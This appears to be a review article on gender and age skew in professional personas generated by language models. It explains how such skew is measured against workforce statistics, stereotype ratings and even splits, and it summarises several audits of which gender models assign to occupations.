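# Gender and age skew in professional personas generated by language models, and its effects on synthetic data and evaluations

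## What is a generated professional persona, and how is skew in it measured?

A generated professional persona is a short profile of an invented worker, written by a language model. It usually includes a name, job title, gender, age and biography. Users often ask for invented people such as a nurse for a short story, six customers for a design workshop or forty applicants for a vacancy. They usually supply little more than the job title, and the model fills in the rest. When researchers repeat the same request hundreds or thousands of times and count the results, the mix of genders and ages often differs from that of real workforces. This difference is called skew.

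The request can be very short. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, collected more than 1.5 million personas from four models with the instruction "Generate a profile for:", a job title and the words "in the United States". The models replied in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields, with seven fields per person. A made-up reply for a lawyer would look like this:

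```json
{
  "name": "Denise Kowalczyk",
  "age": 41,
  "gender": "female",
  "ethnicity": "White",
  "salary": 135000,
  "motivations": "Wants employees of small firms to know their rights.",
  "biography": "Denise finished law school in 2010 and has practised employment law in Milwaukee for fifteen years. She mentors first-year associates."
}
```

Other researchers ask models for prose. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write a story opening about a main character in a given occupation. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked for narratives of up to 300 words from four successive training stages of OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. They ran each request in two versions. One states the worker's gender, so they could compare how the model writes about women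 and men in the same job. The other leaves gender unstated, and only this version measures which gender the model picks.

### Where gender and age appear

Denise's gender appears in the gender field, her first name and the "she" of her biography. The field is the easiest to count, but a story has no fields, so researchers must infer gender from the text. Chen and colleagues inferred it from the character's first name, using software that estimates how likely a name is to belong to a woman or a man. They dropped only names that scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a name slightly more common among women still counted as a woman's. The software's answer matched their hand labels for 98.77% of the 3,000 stories they checked.

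Gadhia and colleagues considered using pronouns to identify a worker's gender but decided against it. A story may have several characters, which can make it hard to tell whom "he" or "she" refers to, and a first-person story may never use either word for its narrator. The second problem occurred in 15.9% of the narratives for which they had stated the gender. They instead had another language model read each narrative and label the worker male, female or none. It recovered the stated gender in 90.5% of cases, gave the opposite one in 5.5% and answered "none" in 4.0%. Errors of that size matter when the gap being measured is five percentage points, but hardly matter when a model turns a mostly male job into a mostly female one.

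Names do not always indicate gender either. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, a study of invented patients rather than workers, nine of the 250 names from GPT-3.5 were gender-neutral, so the researchers had to record those patients' gender as unknown. Removing names and pronouns also would not necessarily make a profile gender-neutral. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes a neural network that predicted the gender of real job applicants from their summaries of past work. Its accuracy was 80%, and 72% after the researchers balanced the men and women on occupation, degree and age. This result from human résumés does not establish whether generated biographies carry equally strong traces of gender, though a model trained on human text could well reproduce them.

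Denise's profile also indicates age in three ways, through an age field, a graduation date and a count of years in practice. The age field can be read directly, but estimating age from a graduation date requires assuming how old people are when they graduate. Someone who finished law school at 25 in 2010 is about 41 in 2026, but a career changer who finished at 40 is about 56, and assuming graduation at 25 would make that person's estimated age fifteen years too low. Estimating age from years in practice requires a similar assumption about when people start, and career breaks add more error, since fifteen years of practice may take twenty years to accumulate. The audits that report ages mostly use stated ages.

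### Who uses personas

Van der Linden and colleagues list user-experience research, product development, hiring simulations and synthetic data among the uses of such profiles. Product designers use a handful of personas to represent future customers. Makers of training data have a model write for, or as, thousands of different personas to vary the text. Builders of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, need fictional applicants, clients or patients to present to the model they are testing.

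These users do not all need the same thing from a persona set. A simulation of the US legal job market should have roughly the real proportion of women among its lawyers, but a designer with only five personas cannot reproduce a proportion such as 42.9%. Skew therefore has to be defined relative to a stated baseline.

### Three baselines

A baseline is the distribution to which researchers compare the generated personas. The most common baseline is official workforce statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the percentage of women in each occupation from a national household survey. In its 2025 averages, women are 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 87.3% of registered nurses, 42.9% of lawyers, 26.4% of chefs and head cooks, and 5.1% of firefighters.

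Official figures have gaps. The BLS gives no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, which excludes actors and emergency physicians. The 2025 averages omit October because a government shutdown stopped data collection that month. A bigger problem is that the job titles people use in prompts, such as "doctor" or "entrepreneur", may not match a BLS category. Gadhia and colleagues matched "entrepreneur" to "Managers, all other" because no category was closer. They matched "doctor" to "Other physicians", a category in which 41.7% of workers were women in 2025; van der Linden and colleagues, using 2023 data, put the share for doctors at 46%. Surgeons have a separate category, at 25.9%. An apparent error of a few percentage points in a generated set of doctors may therefore come from the choice of BLS category.

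For age, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes medians by occupation. The median in 2025 was 38.6 for software developers and 46.4 for lawyers. Across all employed people it was 42.2 in 2024, according to the BLS table *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. That table does not separate women from men. Another BLS table does, but only for broad groups of occupations, so neither gives the median age of women lawyers.

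Outside the United States, the reference has to change. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) uses the International Labour Organization's estimates of global employment to study a different question, which is what jobs models give to invented people. It finds that models choose high-status occupations far too often.

Human stereotypes are the second baseline. Chen and colleagues took ratings from a 2003 study by Kennison and Trofe, whose participants placed occupations on a scale from 1 (entirely female) to 7 (entirely male), and converted each rating into a percentage:

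$$\text{male association} = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{6} \times 100\%$$

A rating of 5.5 becomes 75% men. This conversion is convenient but somewhat questionable, because a person who rates a job 5.5 has not estimated that three in four of its workers are men. The ratings are also more than twenty years old. They are still useful for diagnosing skew. If a model's personas resemble the ratings more than the workforce, that suggests the model has learned what people associate with jobs rather than who does them.

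The third baseline is an even split, half women and half men in every occupation. It needs no data and never goes out of date, but it can differ greatly from the actual workforce. For example, an evenly split set of preschool teachers has about seventeen times the actual share of men.

Kay, Matuszek and Munson used the same three-way division in 2015 for pictures of workers in Google's image search, calling the options the reality, stereotype and balanced models. None of them is fair by default. Workforce figures record who holds a job now, including the effects of past discrimination, and a persona set that copies them can make those effects look natural. Van der Linden and colleagues call the BLS data descriptive for this reason, and Gadhia and colleagues say that models should not have to match it. An even split hides an imbalance that a user may want to study, and few people would want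 to aim for stereotype ratings. The choice of target mix therefore depends on what the personas are for.

The choice of baseline also changes the measured skew. Chen and colleagues' ratings lean more male than the BLS workforce figures by an average of 5.4 percentage points across their 106 occupations. Each of their ten models therefore has a deficit of men 5.4 points larger against the ratings than against the BLS figures. This difference depends only on the two baselines, so it would be the same for any model.

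### What two categories leave out

The BLS occupation table reports gender only as the percentage of women. The remainder are men, and there is no category for non-binary workers. The table lists women and racial groups in separate columns, so it has no figure for Black women in law, for example. Van der Linden and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues both limited their analysis to women and men because their baseline includes only those two groups.

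Models sometimes give personas a gender other than man or woman. *AI and inclusion in simulation education and leadership* reports on invented instructors who train health workers through simulated cases. Of the 644 that Google's Gemini generated, 329 (51.1%) were women, 243 men, 44 non-binary and 28 "other". Dropping the last two groups to match a two-gender baseline raises the measured share of women to 57.5%.

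*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) treats non-binary personas as a separate group and finds that they have the narrowest range of jobs, with creative and design work the most common in most of the twelve models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also has a non-binary column. Neither result can be checked against official occupational figures, so researchers can compare models with one another but cannot say how far any model's non-binary personas are from the actual workforce.

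### Measuring one occupation

A single persona is not evidence of skew. To estimate a model's habits, researchers send the same request many times, each time in a fresh conversation so that the model cannot balance a new persona against earlier ones. More repeats give a more precise estimate. Chen and colleagues used 75 stories for each occupation and model. If a model's true rate is 20% women, the share of women in a batch that size will usually fall within nine percentage points of it. Van der Linden and colleagues collected 10,000 profiles for each occupation from three of their four models, which reduces the margin to under one point at the same true rate. Results also depend on the model's settings, especially temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Most audits leave temperature at the default because most users do.

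Let $p$ be the share of women among a model's personas for one occupation and $b$ the share in the baseline. The simplest measure of skew is the deviation, $p - b$, in percentage points, which gives its direction and size.

Two further measures describe variety. The top-1 share is the proportion of personas that have the most common value; for two genders it is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Entropy, which comes from information theory, is

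$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and its unit is the bit. With two genders it runs from 0, when every persona has the same gender, to 1, when the split is even. (A term with a share of zero counts as zero.) The average over the 41 occupations in *Generating the Modal Worker* is 0.66 bits in the BLS data, so real occupations are on the whole less varied than an even split but a good deal more varied than a single-gender set.

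An occupation with 20% women has a gender entropy of $0.2 \times 2.32 + 0.8 \times 0.32$, or 0.72 bits. The table compares four hypothetical models with this occupation.

| Persona set | Women | Deviation (points) | Top-1 share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 20% | 0 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Model A | 85% | +65 | 85% | 0.61 |
| Model B | 0% | −20 | 100% | 0 |
| Model C | 80% | +60 | 80% | 0.72 |
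| Model D | 50% | +30 | 50% | 1.00 |

Model A's personas are nearly as varied in gender as the workforce, but they make a mostly male job mostly female. This happens with Gemini 2.5, where 85% of software developer personas are women, compared with 20% of software developers in the BLS data that van der Linden and colleagues used. Model B deviates much less from the workforce, but its personas include no women. It scores better than Model A on deviation and worse on entropy. Model C has exactly the same entropy as the workforce even though its gender shares are reversed, because the entropy formula gives the same result for 20% and 80%. An audit therefore has to report variety and direction separately.

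Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish modal from distributional generation. In modal generation, a model gives nearly every persona in an occupation the same value of an attribute such as gender. In distributional generation, it varies the attribute across personas, as in a real population, though possibly in the wrong proportions. Model B is modal, while A, C and D are distributional to varying degrees and have the proportions wrong. The boundary is not sharp, but the audit uses a top-1 share above 90% as one marker of concentration. A distributional model needs its proportions corrected, but a modal model has in effect classified the job as male or female, and correcting its average could simply turn an all-male job into an all-female one.

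For age, the average and standard deviation replace the share of women and entropy. The standard deviation measures how far ages typically lie from their average. Both figures are needed because a set of accountants who are all 40 can have the same average age as a set ranging from 22 to 64. *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models* therefore reports both. The average ages for the models it tested fall between 35 and 40, and Xinghuo, the model whose personas vary least in age, has a standard deviation of 7.2 years.

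### Measuring many occupations at once

Averaging the deviations over $N$ occupations gives one figure for a whole model:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - b_i)$$

Chen and colleagues use this formula with men's shares in place of women's, so a negative result in their paper means too few men. The average can hide errors because opposite ones cancel. If two occupations are each half women, and a model makes everyone in one a woman and everyone in the other a man, the average deviation is zero even though the model is off by 50 percentage points in both. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this, but the result no longer shows whether the model produces too many women or too few. The average also gives each occupation equal weight, so the 57,000 judges and magistrates in the United States count as much as its 3.5 million registered nurses.

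*When LLMs Imagine People* uses the L1 gap, which adds up the absolute differences between the allocations of men and of women over all occupations. It compares the men and women generated by the same model, so it needs no outside baseline, but it also cannot show whether the workforce has a gap of the same size.

Similar caution is needed when researchers reverse the request by giving the model a person's name and asking for the job, as in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). In that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of the men engineers, but men could still be a much smaller share of its engineers. If it had also made all the women engineers, the profession would be split almost evenly between men and women.

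Rank correlation ignores levels and looks at order. List the occupations from the most female to the most male, once by the model's shares and once by the baseline's, and compare the lists. Chen and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which goes through every pair of occupations and checks whether both lists put the two in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $R$ in reverse order, and leaving ties aside,

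$$\tau = \frac{C - R}{C + R}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. GPT-4o's tau against the BLS shares is 0.54, so the two rankings put about 77% of occupation pairs in the same order. If a model's share of women were 15 percentage points above the BLS share in every occupation, its tau would still be 1. A model can therefore generate far too many women and still rank occupations in the same order as the BLS data.

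Skew across occupations can take two forms, shift and stereotype exaggeration. Shift is a group's overall over- or underrepresentation across occupations. Stereotype exaggeration makes occupations that already lean towards one group lean further towards it. If three jobs have 20%, 50% and 80% women, a model that returns 35%, 65% and 95% has a shift of 15 points and no exaggeration. A model that returns 5%, 50% and 95% has no shift at the middle job, but it widens the range from 60 points to 90, a slope of 1.5. A slope below 1 would mean that the model had reduced the differences between jobs.

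Van der Linden and colleagues estimate both with a logistic regression, a curve that keeps predicted shares between 0% and 100%. In outline,

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + \beta\,(b_i - b_{\text{med}})$$

where $b_{\text{med}}$ is the share of women in the median occupation, about 36% in their sample. The intercept $\alpha$ gives the shift at that occupation, and the slope $\beta$, after conversion to a scale on which 1 means parity with the BLS, gives the exaggeration. Their pooled estimate of $\alpha$ for women is −0.85, which corresponds to a predicted share of 29.9%, and so to a shift of −6.1 points.

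Yet the same audit finds women modestly overrepresented when it averages the deviations over all occupations. The two results are compatible because the plain average gives every occupation equal weight, including those where a model makes a mostly male job mostly female, while the regression estimates the shift at a single point on a fitted curve and gives less weight to outlying occupations.

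## Given a job title, which gender does a model choose?

Most models in published audits give nearly every persona in an occupation the same gender, usually the majority gender in the real workforce. When a model's choice differs from the workforce majority, it more often makes a mostly male job mostly female than the reverse.

The clearest evidence comes from van der Linden and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium on 41 occupations, using a single fixed prompt that gave no instructions about balance. They generated 10,000 profiles per occupation with each model except DeepSeek, which supplied only 1,000 because its interface could not handle large batches efficiently. These counts add up to about 1.27 million profiles, fewer than the 1.5 million the researchers report. The difference barely affects the results, since even 1,000 profiles are enough to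 estimate a gender's share to within about three percentage points.

### One gender per job

In three of the four models, nearly all personas for the typical occupation have the same gender. The median top-1 share is 1.00 for DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Gemini. With two genders, entropy always falls as the top-1 share rises, so these medians convert directly into median entropies of less than 0.05 bits for DeepSeek and Mistral, about 0.08 for GPT-4 and about 0.50 for Gemini. The BLS average is 0.66 bits, which corresponds to a split of roughly 83 to 17.

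These differences are easy to notice in use. If someone makes 20 separate requests for a persona in a job where GPT-4's top-1 share is 0.99, all 20 personas will have the same gender about 82% of the time. At Gemini's median share of 0.89, this happens about 10% of the time. For 20 workers drawn at random from a real occupation with an 83 to 17 gender split, it happens about 2% of the time.

Gemini generates the most varied personas of the four models, but it still defaults to a stereotype for some jobs, including housekeeper and cook. All four models make housekeepers overwhelmingly Hispanic and female. In the other occupations, ethnicity varies more between models than gender does, but both are more concentrated than in the workforce.

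The gender a model picks has almost no effect on the persona's pay. In the BLS figures, men earn more than women in the same occupation, with a median gap of about $7,000 a year. The median gap in each of the four models is zero. This comparison excludes jobs for which a model produced only men or only women.

A model that always picked the workforce's majority gender would exaggerate every imbalance and never reverse one. The four models come fairly close to this. In 137 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the personas have the same majority gender as the workforce. The other 27 are reversals, and in 20 of those, a mostly male job has mostly female personas.

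Gemini makes 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, while women are 15% of engineers in the BLS data. Image generators err in the opposite direction. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), 96–97% of the engineers in generated pictures are men.

Author and biologist personas also include a much higher share of women than the workforce in those jobs. The surplus is smaller for nurses, childcare workers and primary school teachers, partly because an occupation that is already 87% female can gain at most 13 percentage points. The largest surpluses of men are in manual jobs such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician.

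### The switch from men to women

The regression described in the previous section can also show how abruptly each model moves from male to female personas. The fitted share of women reaches 50% at a workforce share of

$$b^{*} = b_{\text{med}} - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ taken before any conversion. Applying this to the coefficients that van der Linden and colleagues publish, and working out the fitted shares ten points on either side of the 36% median, gives the following.

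| Model | Fitted share of women where the workforce has 26% | Fitted share where the workforce has 46% | Workforce share at which the curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16% | 80% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 93% | 37% |
| Mistral Medium | 10% | 84% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 44% | 50% |

Two occupations whose shares of women differ by 20 percentage points in the workforce differ by 88 points in DeepSeek's fitted output. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral all switch from generating mostly men to mostly women when women make up about 37% of an occupation's workforce. These three models therefore tend to generate women for a job that is 40% female, even though most of its real workers are men. A threshold below one half is enough to produce both exaggerated segregation and more reversals towards women than towards men, without any special treatment of particular jobs.

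Gemini's curve is flatter and crosses at about 50%, so it does not have this built-in tilt. Its reversals come from individual occupations that lie far from the curve. For example, the curve gives 9% women for a job whose workforce is 15% women, but Gemini produces 78% for engineers.

Van der Linden and colleagues describe the exaggeration as small when they compare the models. On their converted scale, where 1 is parity, the slopes are 1.05 for Gemini and between 1.17 and 1.19 for the other three. That scale is not very sensitive. DeepSeek's unconverted slope is about four times Gemini's, yet their converted slopes differ by only 0.14. Real occupations already range from almost no women to almost all women, so even a model that made every job entirely male or entirely female could not stretch the range much further. The table above better shows what happens to jobs with a more even mix of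 men and women.

### Whether women are overrepresented overall

Whether these models generate too many women in general is less clear. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that women are systematically overrepresented, but in their pooled regression the generated share of women is 6.1 points below the BLS share at the median occupation.

The difference between a plain average and one point on a fitted curve explains only part of this discrepancy, because the curves for individual models also disagree with the pooled curve. At the same median occupation, women's share is above the BLS share by 10.7 points in GPT-4, 9.1 in DeepSeek and 6.9 in Mistral, and below it by 7.6 points in Gemini. These four differences average +4.8 points, so pooling the data reversed the sign from positive to negative.

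The results depend a good deal on the choice of regression. The published figures come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to outlying occupations. The appendix also has coefficients from an ordinary regression, which can be converted into percentage points in the same way.

| Model | Shift at the median occupation, robust regression | Same shift, ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
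| GPT-4 | +10.7 | +10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| Mistral Medium | +6.9 | +10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | +1.4 |

With ordinary regression, all four models are above the BLS share. The researchers also got +1.4 for Gemini when they left out the occupations with the highest and lowest shares of women. Gemini's negative result therefore depends on the robust method, probably because that method gives less weight to occupations such as engineer and software developer, where Gemini's surplus of women is largest. That is reasonable for describing a typical job, but less so for measuring how many women Gemini generates.

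The pooled intercept of −0.85 is still odd because it is close to Gemini's (−0.93) and far from those of the other three models, which lie between −0.13 and −0.29. The robust procedure may treat the other models' all-or-nothing results as outliers and fit mainly to Gemini's more moderate ones, but this is a guess.

The published estimates are also less certain than their asterisks suggest. The ordinary regression's standard errors give a 95% range of roughly 36% to 58% women for GPT-4 at the median occupation, and 27% to 49% for Gemini. The BLS share of 36% is at the very bottom of GPT-4's range and well inside Gemini's. The robust standard errors are about forty times smaller for GPT-4. They seem to reflect the number of personas, since DeepSeek, with a tenth of the profiles, has standard errors about four times those of the other models. But ten thousand profiles of an electrician provide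 no information about other occupations, so the relevant sample size for a general claim about jobs is closer to 41.

Another limitation is that the significance tests don't compare the fitted share of women with the share in the workforce. The appendix tests each intercept against zero, which corresponds to 50% women, so a small p-value shows only that the fitted share differs from half.

GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral probably generate too many women at the median occupation, since every version of the regression puts them 7 to 11 points above the BLS share. It is unclear whether Gemini generates too many or too few overall. These figures don't describe the gender mix within a single job. DeepSeek's curve gives about 45% women at the median because, in its output, slightly under half of the jobs around that point are nearly all women and the rest are nearly all men.

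### More women in the same order

Stories about workers show a much larger surplus of women. Chen and colleagues tested ten models released in 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, three versions of Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, three sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.2 3B. The story prompt does not mention gender, so it gave no obvious sign that gender was being tested.

Women are the main characters in about 65% to more than 80% of a typical model's stories. The median share of men across the 106 occupations is below 20% in every model and below 10% in some, compared with 47.3% in the BLS data and 56.5% in the stereotype ratings. Averaged over occupations, the share of men is lower than in the BLS data by 14.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the smallest gap, and by 29.2 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, the largest. The gap has no simple relation to model size, since it is 28.4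 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 17.2 for the 27-billion one. Some neutral or slightly male occupations, such as lawyer and emergency medical worker, are mostly female in the stories.

Chen and colleagues report that 35 of the 106 occupations have at least 80% female characters "across the 10 LLMs tested", while only five have at least 80% male characters. They do not specify whether an occupation must reach 80% in every model or only when the ten models' stories are combined. The figure of 35 cannot be the count for a single model, because a model whose median share of men is below 20% has at least 53 occupations that are more than 80% female. The lower figure would make sense if it counts occupations that reach the threshold in all ten models. In either case, it understates how many occupations are at least 80% female in any one of these models.

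This surplus is much larger than the one in the structured profiles. The difference could come from the format, since only a story needs a protagonist. It could also come from the models or the occupations, because the two audits share no model version and use different lists of jobs. Running both prompts on the same models and occupations would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

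The order of the occupations has changed much less than the level. In all ten models, the order is closer to that in the stereotype ratings than to that in the BLS data. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Kendall's tau is 0.64 against the ratings and 0.54 against the BLS data, which means that 82% and 77% of occupation pairs are in the same order. The gap is smallest for GPT-4o (0.57 and 0.54) and largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 and 0.34).

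The result goes in the same direction for all ten models, but seven of them come from Google and may share training data, so the ten may not be independent evidence. The comparison also favours the ratings. Kennison and Trofe's participants rated the same job titles that appear in the prompts, such as "writer" and "author", whereas the BLS puts those two in one category. Any mismatch between a title and its BLS category lowers the agreement with the BLS data, even if a model has learned the composition of the workforce perfectly. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. There is good evidence that the models keep a conventional ordering of jobs by gender, but weaker evidence that they follow stereotypes rather than labour data.

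The share of women can rise in every job without changing the conventional order of jobs from most male to most female, but the rise does change which jobs are mostly female. If the odds of a female persona triple in every occupation, a job with 10% women goes to 25%, one with 50% goes to 75%, and one with 90% goes to 96%. The order is the same, but the evenly split job is now mostly female.

Gadhia and colleagues found the same combination in OLMo 3, using 15 occupations and BLS data for 2025. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the model's personas are female more often than workers in the BLS data. This tendency grows during post-training, which roughly triples the base model's odds of generating a female persona. Occupation still has by far the largest effect. The odds of a female persona are about eight times higher for a secretary than for an artist, and more than 160 times lower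 for a carpenter than for an artist. Mechanics and carpenters remain the least likely to be female.

The choice of jobs might have influenced this result, because Gadhia and colleagues deliberately included mostly male occupations that the base model tended to make female. They therefore checked the base model on the full pool of 84 titles, and its share of women exceeded the BLS share for nearly all of them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' prompt, theirs tells the model to fill in missing details and gives gender as an example. The surplus of women thus appears whether or not the prompt draws attention to gender.

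Besides the job title, education and temperature affected which gender OLMo 3 chose. Each prompt stated whether the worker had attended university, and a degree doubled the odds of a female persona in the same occupation. A higher temperature reduced those odds. Someone who adds a sentence about education to a persona prompt may therefore change the gender mix without meaning to, and an audit that uses job titles alone would not predict the change.

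### Teams of invented experts

Developers sometimes assemble several copies of a language model into a team and have the model write an identity for each member. *Identity by Design?*, which Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues presented at a workshop in October 2025, studied one such system, called Pool of Experts. The model first writes a description of a psychologist. The psychologist then writes the identities of a project manager, a varying number of subject experts and a final decision maker. The researchers ran this with 13 models, 13 psychological frameworks for describing people (such as the Big Five personality traits) and five sets of reasoning tasks, and collected 42,045 descriptions.

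They did not specify the psychologist's gender for 10,615 of these, about a quarter. In this group, 72% of the psychologists were women and 19% were men. The experts were 58% women and 33% men. Project managers (40% women, 36% men) and final decision makers (35% women, 33% men) were nearly balanced. The remaining descriptions were non-binary or had no clear gender.

The skew in these shares is relative to an even split, because "expert" and "final decision maker" are roles in a piece of software and have no workforce baseline. The gender labels are also less certain than those based on names, because another model, GPT-4o mini, assigned them partly from the style and content of each description. It may have labelled an empathetic description as a woman's because of its own associations. Rampazzo and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model to judge another is circular, and they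 did not calibrate the labels against human ratings.

The researchers also ran the system with a psychologist who was explicitly a woman or a man, and in some models this changed the gender of the rest of the team. The table gives the share of descriptions labelled female, including the psychologist's own.

| Model | Psychologist's gender unspecified | Psychologist is a woman | Psychologist is a man |
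|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 27% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 25% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90% | 86% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 tend to give a psychologist teammates of the opposite gender, while Llama 4 Scout tends to give them teammates of the same gender. Across all models, 48% of the experts were women when the psychologist was a woman, and 76% were women when the psychologist was a man.

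In the column where the gender is unspecified, the model still writes the psychologist first, usually as a woman, and the later descriptions may respond to that choice. The 75% share of male descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore come from balancing a team that began with a woman, rather than from a preference for male experts. Van der Linden and colleagues and Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by starting a new conversation for every persona, so their results may not apply when someone asks for a list of ten engineers in one message.

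Averages over the whole experiment can also mislead. When the psychologist's gender is unspecified, Claude Sonnet 4 is about as skewed as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in the opposite direction. Rampazzo and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 as more balanced, and it produces 44% women and 43% men over all the settings of the psychologist's gender. But these figures combine settings with a large majority of men and one with a large majority of women.

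### Which models the results describe

The two Claude models came out about three months apart, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. An audit's publication date is also a poor guide to the age of the model it tests. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, tested GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, though their paper was published in November 2026. They found a slight majority of men in 360 stories about a day in a worker's life. The model's age may explain why this result seems to conflict with the other audits.

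The researchers connected to the model through four countries and collected ten stories for each of nine professions in each country. Civil engineers were women in six of the ten stories requested through Germany and in none of those requested through India. The prompt did not name a country, and with so many comparisons, a difference this large could occur by chance. The overall male majority is a little more informative, though it also depends on how the researchers read ambiguous stories, which they assigned to a man or a woman using descriptive language as well as names and pronouns.

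When ordered by model release date rather than publication date, the story experiments suggest a shift from male to female protagonists. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, wrote 82% male protagonists in Chen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5 had a slight male majority, and the ten models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote mostly about women. The prompts and occupations varied, so the direction of this shift is more reliable than its size.

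The gender mix within a job may be changing too. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, 97% of GPT-4's nurses are women, compared with 86% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's figure is very close to the 87.3% of registered nurses who are women in the BLS data for 2025. The comparison is indirect because the models in that study invented the whole person, including the job, so the share of women among nurses also depends on how many women each model created overall. One occupation is also too little evidence to show that GPT-5 has stopped assigning a single gender to most jobs.

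The newest text models in published audits appear to be 2025 releases, such as GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and OLMo 3. Providers have retired some of the versions that van der Linden and colleagues tested, so nobody can rerun those experiments with a different prompt or temperature. Anyone generating personas with a newer model would have to measure its gender shares for each occupation.

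## Do models make men engineers and women heads of HR?

In most of the models researchers have tested, male personas are more likely than female ones to be engineers, and female personas are more likely to work in healthcare, creative jobs or human resources (HR). The size of the difference varies a lot between models and prompts. None of the published audits counts heads of HR separately, so the evidence that models make women heads of HR is indirect.

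In most of the audits in the previous section, researchers fixed the job and counted the genders. They can also let the model choose the job, either for a person whose name or gender they supply or for someone the model invents entirely. The percentages from these two approaches look alike but measure different things.

### Men among engineers and engineers among men

Suppose a model assigns the job of engineer to 10% of the men it generates and 5% of the women. The share of men among its engineers then depends on how many men and women it generates.

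| Personas generated | Male engineers | Female engineers | Men among engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 men, 500 women | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| 200 men, 800 women | 20 | 40 | 33% |

In both rows a man is twice as likely as a woman to be an engineer, but in the second row most engineers are women. In general,

$$\frac{\text{male engineers}}{\text{female engineers}} = \frac{\text{engineers as a share of men}}{\text{engineers as a share of women}} \times \frac{\text{men}}{\text{women}}$$

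A model can therefore associate engineering with men and still produce mostly female engineers, as long as it generates enough women.

### Jobs for named men and women

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* reports the most extreme figure for engineers. The researchers asked four models from 2024 for a 200-word description of a person, followed by a list of attributes that included an occupation. One version of the prompt gave only a first name, taken from the 100 most popular US baby names of the past century for each gender. They ran each name five times, which gave 500 descriptions of men and 500 of women per model. The other version stated the gender, and they ran it 50 times for each gender. The table shows the main jobs they report.

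| Model | Men, name only | Women, name only | Men, gender stated | Women, gender stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | engineer 95.2% | teacher 24.4%, engineer 22.2% | engineer 100% | engineer 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | graphic designer 47.6%, teacher 21.6% | graphic designer 33.6%, social worker 33.0% | teacher 54%, software engineer 24% | environmental scientist 44%, graphic designer 24% |
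| Llama 3.1 70B | software engineer 19.8% | marketing specialist 14.0% | software engineer 44% | teacher 54% |
| Command R+ | financial analyst 31.6%, teacher 18.8% | social worker 26.8%, artist 14.2% | lawyer 30%, finance 16% | CEO 18%, prima ballerina 10% |

When the prompt gives only names, Claude's percentages amount to 476 male and 111 female engineers. Men are therefore 81% of its engineers, close to the BLS share of about 85%. But nearly every man is an engineer, which is unrealistic because only a few per cent of employed men are. When the prompt states the gender, the share of men among Claude's engineers falls to 56%. The 81% and 56% figures both depend on the researchers' decision to request equal numbers of men and women.

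The prompt may also have inflated Claude's figure. It required a single word or number per attribute, so a model that follows it strictly has to shorten both "software engineer" and "civil engineer" to "engineer". The other three models often gave longer titles.

Stating the gender narrows the gap between men and women in engineering from 73 percentage points to 20 in Claude, but widens it in GPT-4o mini. With names only, 4.4% of GPT-4o mini's men and at most 4.2% of its women are software engineers. With the gender stated, 24% of the men and at most 4% of the women are. It is therefore hard to predict whether replacing a name with an explicit gender will make a given model's job choices more or less stereotyped.

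Age also affects the choice of job. The prompts either named a generation or used first names that were popular only in that generation, with 50 descriptions per generation and version. Teacher is the most common job for baby boomers (born 1946–1964) in all four models and both versions, with shares from 26% to 90%. When the prompt names the generation, GPT-4o mini makes 90% of baby boomers teachers, 38% of Generation X marketing managers, 72% of millennials digital marketing specialists and 58% of Generation Z social media managers. These figures pool men and women, so they can't show whether older women get different jobs from older men.

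The study defines Generation Alpha as people born from 2013 to 2023, so the oldest were about 11 when GPT-4o mini came out. Yet the model makes 16% of them software developers and only 38% students. It may be failing to account for their age or describing them as future adults. Either way, a generation label is a poor substitute for a stated age in a persona prompt.

### Models that invent the whole person

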